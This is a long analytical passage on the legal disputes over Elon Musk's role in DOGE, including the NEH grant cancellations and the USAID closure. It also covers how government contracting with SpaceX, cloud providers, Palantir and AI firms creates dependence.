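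Musk's official job was unclear. In February 2025 a White House official, Joshua Fisher, told a court that Musk was a senior adviser to the president who did not work for DOGE and had no authority to make government decisions. About two weeks later President Trump told Congress that Musk headed DOGE. Several lawsuits depend on which account was more accurate.

### What the president's orders allowed

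Trump created DOGE by executive order on 20 January 2025, renaming the U.S. Digital Service, a White House technology office founded in 2014. Tanya Chutkan, a federal district judge in Washington, D.C., describes the order in her opinion in *State of New Mexico v. Musk* (2025). The order's official aim was to modernise the government's software. It set up a temporary organisation within DOGE that was to close on 4 July 2026, but gave DOGE itself no closing date. It also required every agency head to form a DOGE team inside the agency and give DOGE "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records and computer systems.

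By 26 February Trump had signed five more orders, which widened the job to hiring, regulations, grants and contracts. The February order on hiring shows how an adviser's opinion can become binding by default. If a DOGE team lead judged that a vacancy should stay empty, the agency could not fill it unless the agency head decided otherwise. A secretary who wanted to fill every vacancy DOGE objected to had to overrule each objection separately.

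### Inside the agencies

Fourteen states sued Musk and DOGE in February 2025. Their complaint describes in detail how DOGE worked, but its claims are allegations, which Judge Chutkan had to accept as true at that stage of the case. The states alleged that DOGE had entered at least 17 agencies. By their account, the acting Treasury secretary refused to halt payments, DOGE staff warned him of "legal risk" if he didn't comply, and he was soon on leave. They also alleged that on 2 February DOGE got full access to the systems that pay Social Security benefits, tax refunds and federal wages.

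The states described similar pressure elsewhere. At the Energy Department, lawyers and information staff opposed giving DOGE access to the computer systems, and a DOGE representative then became the department's chief information officer. Labor Department leaders allegedly told employees to do whatever Musk's team asked and not to worry about security protocols.

Access to personnel systems let DOGE reach almost the whole government at once. On 28 January the Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal employment, emailed more than 2.3 million employees and contractors, offering them pay and benefits until September if they resigned by 6 February. The email was titled "Fork in the Road", the same title Musk had used for an email to Twitter's staff after buying the company, and the states took this as a sign that he was behind it.

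An agency head can ignore an ordinary adviser's memo. If the states are right, DOGE's staff could often act without the agency head, because they could halt payments themselves and officials who objected risked losing their jobs.

### How two DOGE staff cancelled the humanities grants

The evidence is much better for one small agency, the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), because a court made the government hand over its files. Federal judge Colleen McMahon (2026) reconstructed the events in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, using emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

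Congress set up the NEH in 1965 to support research, teaching and public programmes in the humanities. By law, its chair awards the grants but must normally wait for advice from a council of private citizens. The agency almost never cancelled a grant after awarding it. Adam Wolfson, who had worked there for about two decades, could recall only a couple of cancellations, and in the examples he remembered the recipient had broken the terms.

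In early 2025 Trump ordered agencies to stop funding diversity, equity and inclusion, environmental justice and what he called "gender ideology". Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) rated every grant awarded since January 2021 by its connection with these subjects, as high, medium, low or not applicable, but cancelled none of them. On 26 February Trump ordered all agency heads to review their grants and contracts within 30 days, in consultation with DOGE.

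Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE's "Small Agencies Team" met the NEH's leaders on 12 March. Both were in their twenties, and neither had experience in government or in awarding grants. The General Services Administration, which manages federal property and purchasing, formally employed them. Cavanaugh described Steve Davis, a longtime executive at Musk's companies, as "effectively" his manager.

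Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words he called "Detection Codes", including "tribal", "immigrants", "gay", "equality" and "melting pot". He sorted the results under "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants", labels he later admitted were subjective.

Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those that the agency's staff had rated "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description and asked whether it related "at all to DEI". ChatGPT had to begin with yes or no and explain its answer in under 120 characters. Fox never told it what he meant by DEI, and neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

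The question was so broad that ChatGPT answered yes for projects few people would associate with DEI, such as a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes and an attempt to recover damaged ancient writings attributed to Moses. It also answered yes for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, but no for a project in which veterans and others in West Texas would read war literature, citing the West Texas project's focus on veterans. These projects are only one pair and were not identical, but McMahon cites hundreds of other cases in which ChatGPT based its explanation on race, sex or a similar trait.

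Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings and sent the list to Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chair, who did not know that Fox had used ChatGPT. On 31 March Fox told McDonald that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh later testified that no such pressure had come from the White House and that the message was a tactic to speed things up.

McDonald replied the next day that DOGE should spare the grants that clearly had nothing to do with DEI. But he added, "as you've made clear, it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his request. DOGE sent the cancellations over the first three days of April from email addresses outside the agency. They carried McDonald's typed name, which he had allowed DOGE to use.

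DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40, including grants for editions of the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson. McMahon puts the cancellations at more than 1,400 grants and over $100 million. An early DOGE spreadsheet showed about $322 million unspent on 1,295 grants, and she does not explain the difference in her opinion.

McDonald had formal authority over the grants, but Fox and Cavanaugh had real authority. In Aghion and Tirole's model, real authority comes from knowing more than the person who signs, yet these two knew far less about the grants than the agency did. They could overrule McDonald because he believed the president backed them. Expert staff would protect an agency well against a contractor who withholds information, but they did not protect the NEH from Fox and Cavanaugh.

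### What McMahon decided

On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled that DOGE's staff had no legal authority to select or cancel the grants. Congress had given power over NEH grants to the agency's chair and none to DOGE. A president cannot use an executive order to reassign a power that Congress has assigned. Trump's orders did not try to do so anyway, since they told DOGE teams to "advise" agency heads. In a separate case about public records, the government had told the Supreme Court that DOGE was an advisory body with no founding statute, and McMahon used that description against the government.

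She also found that the cancellations violated the First Amendment by punishing people for their views and their association with the previous administration. Using race, religion and sex to choose which grants to cancel violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. The government could not blame ChatGPT for the choices because Fox had adopted its answers as his own.

This is the strongest court finding against DOGE described here, because it is a final judgment based on evidence. It depended on the plaintiffs getting that evidence. In 2025, McMahon thought the plaintiffs had not yet shown that they were likely to win on their claim that DOGE lacked authority. At that point, the public had letters with the acting chair's name at the bottom, and the government had produced only 27 documents, none of which showed DOGE's part in the decisions. After McMahon ordered a fuller search,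 the government produced about 3,700 more.

McMahon declared the cancellations void and ordered the government to withdraw the notices, but she did not order it to pay the grants immediately. Her opinion contains little about Musk himself. Cavanaugh sent updates to DOGE's leaders, but he testified that he had consulted only Fox, McDonald and NEH staff about which grants to cancel. The evidence shows that DOGE's staff took over the agency's grants for several weeks, but not that Musk chose any of the grants to cancel.

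### The closing of USAID

Musk was much more visible in the closing of the U.S. Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran most American foreign aid. The states alleged that he phoned its officials on 1 February 2025, demanded that they let DOGE staff into the building, and threatened to call federal marshals when employees blocked access to secure areas. Two days later DOGE staff gave the agency's acting leaders a list of 58 people to put on leave, nearly all of them senior. The next day the agency put almost everyone else on leave. Musk posted that he had spent the weekend "feeding USAID into the woodchipper". He also said he had asked Trump several times whether he was sure about closing the agency, and that Trump had said yes.

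In March Theodore Chuang, a federal judge in Maryland, ruled that Musk had probably violated the Constitution by acting as an officer without a proper appointment. Chuang based this mainly on the closing of the headquarters and the removal of the website, because he saw no evidence that anyone with the authority to make those decisions had made them. He ordered DOGE to restore employees' access to email and other systems.

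An appeals court suspended his order ten days later. Judge Marvin Quattlebaum thought the evidence so far suggested that Musk was an adviser carrying out the president's policy, and wrote that "unconventional does not necessarily equal unconstitutional". Judge Roger Gregory thought the closure was probably unconstitutional, but agreed to the suspension because he thought the employees had sued the wrong people.

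Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting head of USAID, announced in March that the government was cancelling 83% of the agency's programmes, and his department took over the rest in July. The early evidence could support either of two accounts of Musk's role. Rubio may have made his own decision before the agency closed, in which case Musk was an unusually forceful adviser. Or he may have only approved afterwards what DOGE had already done, in which case Musk had the advantage of acting first. Little of the agency was left to reopen by the time anyone could have established which account was right.

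### When an adviser counts as an officer

The Appointments Clause of the Constitution, on which Chuang relied, requires the Senate's consent to appoint the government's most senior officers. Congress may let the president, a court or the head of a department appoint lesser officers without that consent. The clause does not apply to ordinary employees.

To decide whether someone is an officer, courts ask whether the person holds a continuing position established by law and exercises "significant authority" under federal law. Chutkan explains that whether authority is "significant" depends on how important the matters are, how much discretion the person has and how final the person's decisions are. A person can be an officer even if someone else may review those decisions. An officer who answers only to the president is a principal officer and always needs the Senate's consent.

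A person is an officer only if they have significant authority and their job is more than temporary. Someone who can close an agency has that authority, while a clerk who types grant letters clearly does not. The government argued that Musk's job was temporary because a special government employee can serve only 130 days. Chutkan replied that the Supreme Court had treated an independent prosecutor as an officer even though that job ended with a single investigation. The post of DOGE's leader was also not personal to Musk, since Trump could give it to someone else.

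The government mainly argued that the clause covers only power that a person holds by law, whatever the person does in practice. Musk held no such power, so on this view he could not have violated the clause. Chutkan called this circular. She said it would let a president avoid Senate confirmation by never asking Congress to create a post, and even appoint a "Prime Minister" who vetoed laws.

Her objection is persuasive, but the government had a reasonable concern too. Presidents since Andrew Jackson have relied on powerful advisers whom the Senate never approved. If influence alone made someone an officer, every White House chief of staff would need Senate confirmation. A better test might be whether an agency can reject the advice. When McDonald objected to cancelling some of the humanities grants, DOGE cancelled them anyway.

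McMahon asked whether a job at DOGE carried the power to cancel the grants at all, so she did not use the Appointments Clause, which concerns how someone got the job. On her reasoning, even a Senate-confirmed head of DOGE could not have cancelled the grants, because Congress had given that power to the NEH's chair. Her approach is simpler to apply when a statute names the person who decides. It would help less against an adviser who controlled that person completely but left the formal decision to them.

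### Findings, open claims and government wins

These cases are at very different stages, and news reports often present a decision that lets a lawsuit continue as a ruling that Musk broke the law. The table shows how much each decision settled.

| Date | Decision | What it settled |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Chutkan refuses the states an emergency order against DOGE | The states had not shown imminent harm |
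| March 2025 | Chuang finds that Musk probably violated the Appointments Clause | A preliminary finding, which an appeals court suspended |
| May 2025 | Chutkan lets the states' case continue | Nothing about the facts, since she assumed that the allegations were true |
| June 2025 | The Supreme Court lets DOGE staff see Social Security records | Access while the case continued |
| March 2026 | Chutkan lets part of a case by non-profit groups continue | Again, nothing about the facts |
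| May 2026 | McMahon rules against DOGE over the humanities grants | A final judgment that DOGE's staff lacked authority |
| September 2026 | A court dismisses the case about DOGE and the Treasury's payment systems | A win for the government |

The cases about Musk's own role moved slowly. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *New Mexico v. Musk*, a history of the states' lawsuit, describes how, in March 2025, Chutkan ordered Musk and DOGE to answer written questions. An appeals court suspended her order two weeks later and did not lift the suspension until July. The states later dropped their claims.

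Four non-profit groups, including the Sierra Club, continued a similar lawsuit. In March 2026 Chutkan issued a second opinion for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in *State of New Mexico v. Musk*, and let the groups argue that DOGE lacked legal authority and that its leader needed the Senate's consent. Musk's departure did not end the case, because Chutkan could still cancel policies he had started, and any successor would take his place in the lawsuit.

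But she dismissed the groups' other two claims, and she can no longer rule on much of what DOGE did. She held that complaints about federal firings belong with the boards that handle employment disputes, and that direct challenges to past grant cancellations belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract disputes with the government. In her reading, Congress had left outside groups no way to challenge the firings.

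The two judges disagree about grants. McMahon decided she could hear the humanities case because the plaintiffs relied on the Constitution and on limits to DOGE's legal power, and did not ask her to enforce a contract. The Supreme Court has so far dealt with the issue mainly in brief emergency orders. If a higher court rules that McMahon could not hear the case, it might overturn her order to undo what DOGE did, but that ruling would not contradict her account of DOGE's actions.

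### What DOGE saved and what it left behind

Musk left the government at the end of May 2025, when his 130 days were nearly over. He had once suggested that he could cut $2 trillion from federal spending. DOGE's website later claimed savings of $214 billion, but journalists found large errors in its lists, including an $8 million contract that it had entered as $8 billion.

Federal spending rose from about $6.8 trillion in the 2024 financial year to about $7 trillion in 2025, which rules out savings on the scale Musk first promised. DOGE may still have saved some money, because pensions, health care and interest payments make up most of the budget and were growing anyway. Some cancellations would also save money only in later years. The humanities grants, at just over $100 million, were about one dollar in every 70,000 that the government spent in 2025.

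According to ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026), Cavanaugh, one of the staff who cancelled the grants, testified that he did not regret people losing income, because reducing the deficit from $2 trillion to almost zero mattered more. He and Fox, who also worked on the cancellations, acknowledged that DOGE had not reduced the deficit.

DOGE had a clearer effect on the government's ability to carry out its work. The number of federal civilian employees fell by roughly a tenth during 2025, mostly through resignations and early departures. USAID stopped operating as a separate agency. A later government can hire people and restart programmes, but it cannot quickly replace staff who knew how those programmes worked.

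DOGE faded without a clear ending. In November 2025 the head of the Office of Personnel Management, Scott Kupor, told Reuters that it no longer existed as a central organisation. Soon afterwards DOGE's acting administrator, Amy Gleason, gave the court a statement that Chutkan read as showing it was still running. The July 2026 closing date applied only to the temporary organisation inside DOGE, and some DOGE staff had already moved to other government posts.

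### What Musk's companies gained

Musk's companies had a lot to gain from a friendlier government. When Trump took office, Musk and his companies faced 65 actual or possible actions by 11 federal agencies, according to Democratic staff on a Senate investigations committee. In April 2025 the staff estimated that the companies could owe at least $2.37 billion. The Justice Department had already dropped a case that accused SpaceX of refusing to hire refugees.

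The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is probably the most direct example of a conflict of interest. In January 2025 Musk's social network X announced a partnership with Visa on a payment service, the kind of business the bureau had planned to supervise. The states alleged that his aides entered the bureau on 7 February and began reviewing sensitive personnel and financial records. Musk posted "CFPB RIP" that afternoon. Within days the bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, told its employees to stop work.

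None of this shows how much the companies gained because of Musk's job. The $2.37 billion was an estimate, by Musk's political opponents, of what the companies might have owed if the government had pursued and won the cases. The administration also dropped cases against companies with no ties to him, and Republicans had wanted to weaken the CFPB for years before DOGE existed. A better test would be to compare similar cases against Musk's companies and their rivals to see whether his ended sooner or on easier terms.

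His time in government also cost him money. Tesla's profit in the first three months of 2025 was 71% lower than a year earlier, partly because his politics had put off buyers. That summer Congress ended the tax credit for buying electric cars. SpaceX remained a major government supplier, which gave Musk influence that did not depend on his White House post.

### State capture, or an adviser the president could dismiss

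Many critics see Musk's role in DOGE as state capture by a private individual. After spending heavily on the 2024 election, he gained access to agencies that regulated his companies or bought from them. This is close to David-Barrett's wider definition of state capture. Hellman's original definition required illicit payments, so it does not fit, because Musk's election spending was legal.

Trump's supporters can reasonably point out that he announced before the election that Musk would lead an efficiency commission, so voters knew what they might get. By Musk's own account, Trump approved the closing of USAID. In March 2025 Trump told his cabinet that department heads, not Musk, were in charge of staffing. A month later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent persuaded Trump to replace an acting head of the IRS whom Musk had backed. After leaving the government, Musk campaigned against Trump's main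 tax and spending bill, but Congress passed it.

Someone who had captured the presidency would probably have won more of these disputes. These disputes are not a fair sample, because public quarrels attract more attention than quiet favours. But they make it hard to argue that Musk controlled Trump, and Musk left without the lasting hold over the state that the East India Company had in Britain. Like the Guptas' power, his power inside the government depended on one officeholder. The Guptas' influence collapsed when that officeholder fell, whereas Trump remained president after Musk left, and many of the people Musk had brought in also stayed.

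The reply is a much weaker defence of what DOGE did to everyone else. Trump could give Musk's team his own authority but not powers that Congress had given to other people. DOGE mostly helped the White House get around agency heads, expert councils and Congress's spending decisions, so it concentrated power in the presidency more than in Musk. A president could do the same with staff who own no companies, as Fox and Cavanaugh's work at the NEH suggests.

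Trump's power to dismiss Musk also did not protect people whose interests Trump did not share. Katalin Balog, a philosopher at Rutgers University, had a $60,000 NEH grant to write a book about consciousness during 2025. She said the grant required her to take leave from teaching. DOGE cancelled the part that had not yet been paid in April, and McMahon declared the cancellation unlawful more than four months after her grant year had ended.

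## How contracts turn into dependence

Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, SpaceX, kept its government contracts when he left the White House. A contract usually gives a firm little power at first, because the state can hire someone else or go back to doing the work itself. The firm gains leverage once both options would take too long or cost too much.

### Why governments contract out

SpaceX is also one of the best arguments for contracting out. Späth and Molinero Junior, who are critical of the company's power, credit it with making launches eleven times cheaper than NASA's Space Shuttle in under ten years, mainly by reusing rockets. The Shuttle is a weak benchmark, since it carried a crew on every flight and never came close to making space travel cheap, as NASA had intended. But SpaceX also developed its Falcon 9 rocket for about $300 million, and NASA estimated in 2011 that doing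 so by its own traditional methods would have cost nearly $4 billion.

The contract also ended an earlier U.S. dependence on Russia. After NASA retired the Shuttle in 2011, it had to buy seats for its astronauts on Russian rockets until a SpaceX capsule began carrying them in 2020.

### What a contract leaves out

A firm can save money by improving its engineering or by doing a worse job in ways the contract doesn't forbid. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, model when the second becomes a problem. They start from the fact that no contract covers everything, so whoever controls a prison, for example, decides what its contract leaves open. The contract can specify how many meals prisoners get, but not how a guard should judge when to use force.

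In the model, a manager puts effort e into cutting costs. This saves c(e) but reduces quality by b(e), where b counts only the quality that the contract fails to protect. Each unit of effort costs the manager 1. Society does best if the manager stops when

c′(e) − b′(e) = 1

Here c′ and b′ are the extra saving and the extra loss of quality from one more unit of effort. A private contractor keeps the saving but doesn't bear the loss of quality, so it continues until

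c′(e) = 1

Each further cut saves less than the one before, so the contractor goes too far whenever cuts harm quality. A public manager needs the government's approval for each cut and therefore has to take quality into account, but receives only part of the benefit. That manager stops when

(λ/2)(c′(e) − b′(e)) = 1

λ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how hard the manager is to replace. A manager who is easy to replace gains little from a good idea and so makes little effort.

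As an invented example, suppose that c(e) = 20√e, b(e) = e and λ = 0.5, with all amounts in thousands of dollars.

| | Effort | Money saved | Quality lost | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for society | 25 | 100 | 25 | 50 |
| Private contractor | 100 | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| Public manager | 4 | 40 | 4 | 32 |

The contractor saves five times as much money as the public manager, but the lost quality and the effort cancel out the saving. If the same cuts didn't reduce quality, the contractor would produce a net gain of 100 and the public manager about 44.

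The full model also includes effort to improve quality. A contractor gets half the value of an improvement, while a public manager gets half or less. Contracting out is therefore better when cost cuts do little harm. Keeping the work in-house is better when cost cuts do a lot of harm and either there is little room to improve quality or public employees have as strong an incentive as contractors to improve it.

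Hart and colleagues think governments should probably run prisons themselves. Private prisons in their review were about 10% cheaper, mainly because they paid guards less. In a 15-month comparison in Tennessee, a private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, while two state prisons reported 21 and 51, though differences in reporting may explain part of the gap. In 2016 the US Justice Department's inspector general compared 14 private federal prisons with 14 public ones and also found that the private ones had more safety and security incidents per prisoner in most categories.

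Weapons are better suited to contracting out than the armed forces that use them, because a government can write performance targets into the contract, test the result and benefit from firms' inventions. A government can dismiss a general it suspects of treason, but it might have to wait for a private army to break its contract before acting, and by then it could be too late.

The model doesn't cover software, but its reasoning applies to it fairly well. Software resembles a weapon if an agency can specify exactly what it must do and test the result. A system that pays benefits is harder to contract for in this way because it has to change whenever the law does. In that respect it is closer to foreign policy, which Hart and colleagues would keep in-house because the government would otherwise have to renegotiate each policy change with a contractor who held most of the power.

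Software suppliers may also have a worse incentive than the contractor in the model, who ignores the harm that cutting costs does to quality. A software supplier can save money by writing poor documentation or storing data in a format that other systems can't easily read, and it also gains from the resulting harm because it becomes harder to replace.

### Does outsourcing destroy skill?

Hart and colleagues assume that the government and its contractor are partly locked together from the start. Späth and Molinero Junior describe a lock-in that grows over time, as outsourcing leads to dependence, then leverage, then more outsourcing. They don't treat the loss of in-house skill as a separate step, but it may explain how outsourcing turns into dependence, since an agency that stops doing a job tends to forget how to do it.

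The evidence that outsourcing erodes a government's skills is mixed. Governments often outsource work because they already lack the skills to do it. NASA had already lost its own means of launching astronauts when SpaceX began carrying them, and Späth and Molinero Junior say governments outsourced digital systems partly because the technology was too complicated for them. The Dutch tax authority neglected its expertise even though no private firm took over its work.

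There is better evidence that a contract can stop a government from acquiring a skill. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, reported that the Pentagon relied heavily on contractors to maintain the F-35 fighter aircraft and lacked much of the technical data it needed to do more of the work itself. In March 2023 the aircraft could fly a mission only about 55% of the time, well below the military's goals. Buying the rights to technical data would have been easier while firms were still competing to build the aircraft. The same applies to code and data formats.

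### Space launch

Dependence is most severe in space launch. SpaceX flew 11 of the 12 medium and heavy national security missions in 2025 and all five American missions to the International Space Station, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). SpaceX accounted for 85% of all US launches that year, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Space Force Scrambles as SpaceX Retires Its Major Rocket* (2026).

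The Space Force, the military service that buys most of these launches, has tried to spread the work. Albon (2025), in *Space Force issues $13.5 billion in contracts to 3 launch firms*, reports that the service divided a large set of missions among SpaceX, United Launch Alliance (ULA) and Blue Origin. But ULA's Vulcan rocket developed a booster problem, and much of its work went to SpaceX, according to SatNews' *Space Force Reassigns Six National Security Launches to SpaceX Amid Vulcan Grounding* (2026). SpaceX also won $1.6 billion in July 2026 for 18 Falcon 9 launches, or about $89 million each, according to Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Books $1.6B in Space Force Task Orders*.

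The rivals had a year of major setbacks. Novelly (2026), in *ULA's Vulcan mishap underscores U.S. "launch crisis"*, reports that Vulcan failed again in November, ten minutes into a flight carrying 40 Amazon satellites. Blue Origin's New Glenn had exploded on its launchpad in May and still had to complete the flights it needed for military certification.

The time needed to switch launch providers depends on the direction. When the Space Force moved a GPS satellite from Vulcan to Falcon 9 in spring 2026, ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Reassigns GPS III Launch to SpaceX's Falcon 9* gave late April as the earliest launch date, and the satellite flew on 21 April. Moving work away from SpaceX could take years. In July 2026, two start-ups won the right to compete for military launches, Novelly (2026) reports in *Space Force adds two startups to military's growing list*. But a market study that Novelly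 cites found that established rocket makers typically missed the first launch date of a new rocket by two to four years. New providers averaged fewer than three launches a year during their first five years.

Hiring several suppliers protects a government from one supplier's failure. In 2014 NASA hired both Boeing and SpaceX to carry astronauts. Boeing's capsule had thruster problems on its first flight with a crew in 2024, and its two astronauts came home in a SpaceX capsule the next year. If NASA had chosen only Boeing, it would probably have had to rely on Russia again to carry its astronauts. But hiring two companies didn't ensure that both would build a working capsule, so NASA was left with one reliable American supplier.

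The Space Force says it uses several providers so that the loss of one rocket won't affect national security, and it expects to keep launching in the coming months. That may be right in the short run, but over the next few years SpaceX plans to phase out Falcon 9 in favour of Starship, a much larger rocket that many military satellites aren't designed to fit.

### Cloud computing

Cloud companies rent out computers for storing data and running programs. Späth and Molinero Junior put Amazon's share of the cloud market in 2024 at about 32%, Microsoft's at 23% and Google's at 11%. The federal government spends more than $20 billion a year on cloud services. According to one forecast, that will rise to between $30 billion and $33 billion by the 2028 financial year.

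The largest buyers have moved away from relying on one supplier. The CIA gave Amazon a $600 million contract in 2013 to serve all the intelligence agencies, but in 2020 it chose five companies for the successor contract. The Pentagon planned a single-supplier contract worth up to $10 billion, cancelled it in 2021 after long legal disputes, and then divided a programme worth up to $9 billion among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

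A government can choose among several cloud companies, but an agency may find it hard to leave the one it uses if its programs rely on tools that only that company sells. A GAO review of six agencies found that restrictive software licences had raised costs and reduced choice, for instance by requiring agencies to buy software again before using it in the cloud. Britain's competition authority reported in 2025 that fewer than 1% of cloud customers switched provider each year. Some of those customers were surely satisfied, but the authority also found technical and commercial barriers to switching.

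Laws can remove some of these barriers. Under the European Union's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, a cloud provider can require no more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave, and the Act normally allows 30 days for the move. Rebuilding programs that depend on one company's tools can take much longer, and the Act doesn't require the supplier to do that work.

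In a 2024 survey, federal technology managers expected the share of agencies using only one cloud to fall from 60% to 35% within three years. Späth and Molinero Junior object that using several clouds only spreads the dependence across more companies. That is true if an agency puts its payroll on one cloud and its case files on another, because it then depends on both companies. An agency that can run its payroll on either cloud has a real alternative, but it has to pay to keep both versions working.

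### Palantir and the data platforms

Palantir sells software that joins an organisation's databases and lets staff search them, track cases and assign work. Agencies also build such systems themselves or assemble them from other firms' products, which makes it hard to give a useful figure for Palantir's market share, so the size of its contracts is a better guide to its position. In April 2025 US Immigration and Customs Enforcement gave it $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a platform meant to combine government and commercial data to speed up deportations. That August the US Army combined 75 contracts into one agreement with Palantir, worth up to $10 billion over ten years.

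Combining contracts can get the Army better prices and less paperwork. It also makes Palantir the easiest choice for any Army office with a new data problem, whether or not its software is the best for the job.

Palantir's work for the National Health Service (NHS) in England shows how such a relationship can grow. In March 2020 the company charged the NHS £1 for the first three months of work on a system to track the COVID-19 pandemic. By December it had a two-year contract worth about £23 million. In November 2023 a group led by Palantir won a contract worth up to £330 million over seven years to build a data platform for hospitals and health managers across England.

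This doesn't prove that the NHS was locked in, because the later platform was a far bigger job than the first and other companies bid for it. But by then Palantir had three years' experience with NHS data, which its rivals lacked. Before choosing the winner, the NHS also paid Palantir about £25 million to keep existing work going and prepare to move it to the new platform, and it would have had to pay to leave the old system even if another bidder had won.

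Under the contract, the NHS controls its patient data, and Palantir may use the data only as the NHS instructs. This protects patients and would make it easier to switch suppliers, but switching may still be slow. Over several years, staff build rules, screens and daily routines on top of the data, and a new supplier would have to recreate those too. Other firms sell similar software, but nobody has tested how long a national switch would take.

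### AI models for a dollar

In August and September 2025, AI companies offered their models to federal agencies at nominal prices through the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing office.

| Supplier and model | Price per agency | Length of offer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | $1 | One year |
| Anthropic, Claude | $1 | One year |
| Google, Gemini | $0.47 | Through 2026 |
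| xAI, Grok | $0.42 | 18 months |

Späth and Molinero Junior think that companies making such offers are giving up revenue now to make agencies dependent on them later. This is plausible, and Palantir's £1 contract is a precedent that would encourage companies to try it. But the companies may also have wanted a well-known customer, or each may have wanted to avoid being the only one charging full price. Agencies also benefited, because they got a valuable product for almost nothing. The prices agencies pay after the offers end will be better evidence of dependence than the introductory prices.

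So far there are more substitutes for AI models than for rockets. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The General Services Administration also built a service, USAi, that lets agencies try models from several companies. Actual use could still be split much less equally among the companies than the Pentagon's contract limits.

An agency that uses a model to summarise documents could probably replace the model within days. Replacing a model that helps decide benefit claims would take longer, because the new one might treat borderline cases differently and staff would have to test it on old files first. Späth and Molinero Junior argue that AI creates deeper lock-in than cloud computing because agencies come to adopt the supplier's way of classifying the world. They may be right, but they don't describe an agency that tried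 to switch suppliers and couldn't.

### From dependence to leverage

Some suppliers have threatened or refused governments outright, but an ordinary business decision can also put pressure on a government. SpaceX seems to be retiring Falcon 9 because it expects Starship to be more profitable, so the Space Force has to find other rockets or redesign satellites.

The government also depends on SpaceX more than SpaceX depends on the government. Semafor, citing the company's share prospectus, reports that the US government accounts for about a fifth of its business. SpaceX's Starlink service made $7.1 billion in adjusted profit in 2025, more than the company as a whole. Losing the government's business would therefore hurt SpaceX but probably wouldn't ruin it, whereas the government has no quick replacement for SpaceX. Musk was set to control 85% of the shareholder votes, which would leave other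 investors little chance of overruling him.

Suppliers' leverage is harder to see in cloud computing. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have offered the federal government discounts of up to 75%, which seem to reflect the government's bargaining power as a large customer. The discounts could still make agencies dependent if prices rise after leaving has become expensive. Only the terms of later renewals could show whether that happens.

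### From leverage to more outsourcing

The last step in the loop, from political influence to more contracts, has the weakest support. According to Späth and Molinero Junior, SpaceX's revenue from the Defense Department rose from about $200 million in 2022 to a projected $3 billion in 2025, as Musk's political influence was growing. But SpaceX also had the most reliable rockets for sale. When the Space Force gave it six of Vulcan's launches, Vulcan was grounded, which is enough to explain the decision.

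The government has sometimes spent money to reduce its dependence on SpaceX. It has kept paying the company's rivals, and under a programme called Starshield it hired SpaceX to build military satellites that the Pentagon will own and control. SpaceX would probably have preferred to own those satellites and rent out the service, which suggests that its leverage doesn't decide what the government buys. Ownership doesn't remove the dependence completely, since the Pentagon may still need SpaceX to launch replacements.

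Researchers could test this link properly by comparing agencies that are equally happy with a supplier but differ in how easily they could leave. If the agencies that find it harder to leave go on to buy more from the supplier, and at worse prices, the case for the loop would be much stronger. For now, Späth and Molinero Junior's evidence much better supports the claim that governments have become dependent in some fields than the claim that this dependence reinforces itself.

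### Whether contract remedies work

Some contracts let the government take over a failing service. Britain's Ministry of Justice did this in August 2018 at Birmingham prison, which the security company G4S ran, after inspectors found severe violence and drug use there. The ministry sent in a new governor and extra officers, moved out about 300 prisoners, and took the prison back permanently the next year. It could take over because it already ran about a hundred other prisons and had experienced staff to send.

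A government can also keep services going when a contractor goes bankrupt. Carillion, a British company with about 420 public sector contracts, collapsed in January 2018. Britain's National Audit Office found that most services continued, at an estimated cost to taxpayers of £148 million. Much of the work was cleaning, catering and maintenance, so the government could keep paying the same people to do it. It would be harder to take over a software service from a solvent company that refused to give it up. A government could require the company to deposit its code with a third party, but the code would be little use without engineers who understood it and computers to run it on.

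Under federal guidance, agencies should avoid lock-in and plan for a cloud service suddenly stopping. Rehearsing a move offers better protection than a written plan, since an agency may not discover a missing password or an unreadable file until it tries to switch. Denmark's digital ministry began a real trial in 2025, replacing Microsoft's office software with open-source alternatives to reduce its reliance on foreign suppliers. Replacing word processors at a small ministry is easy, but the trial can at least reveal problems while Microsoft's products are still available. The GPS satellite's quick move to Falcon 9 also depended on preparation, because SpaceX had already launched other satellites of the same type.

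All of these remedies depend on public employees who understand the technology. Someone has to notice that a contract omits the data format, judge whether a renewal price is fair, and run the system if the supplier leaves. The National Audit Office reported in January 2025 that the British government didn't have enough people with both digital and commercial skills. Marietje Schaake proposed in her interview with Stanford HAI that legislatures employ independent technology experts, much as they employ lawyers to help draft laws that will survive in court. Such experts would make lawmakers less reliant on lobbyists, but the agencies that sign the contracts would need their own experts.

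## When the supplier and the state disagree

A supplier's leverage over a government is hard to measure while the two want the same thing. Open disputes are rare, but several since 2022 show what each side could withhold and how far it was willing to go.

### The threat to retire Dragon

Days after Elon Musk left the White House, he and President Trump quarrelled in public over Trump's tax and spending bill. On 5 June 2025 Trump suggested that the government could save billions by ending its contracts with Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would immediately begin retiring Dragon, the capsule that carries NASA's astronauts to the International Space Station. Without it, NASA would have had to buy seats from Russia again. Musk withdrew the threat a few hours later, after a stranger on X advised both men to cool off.

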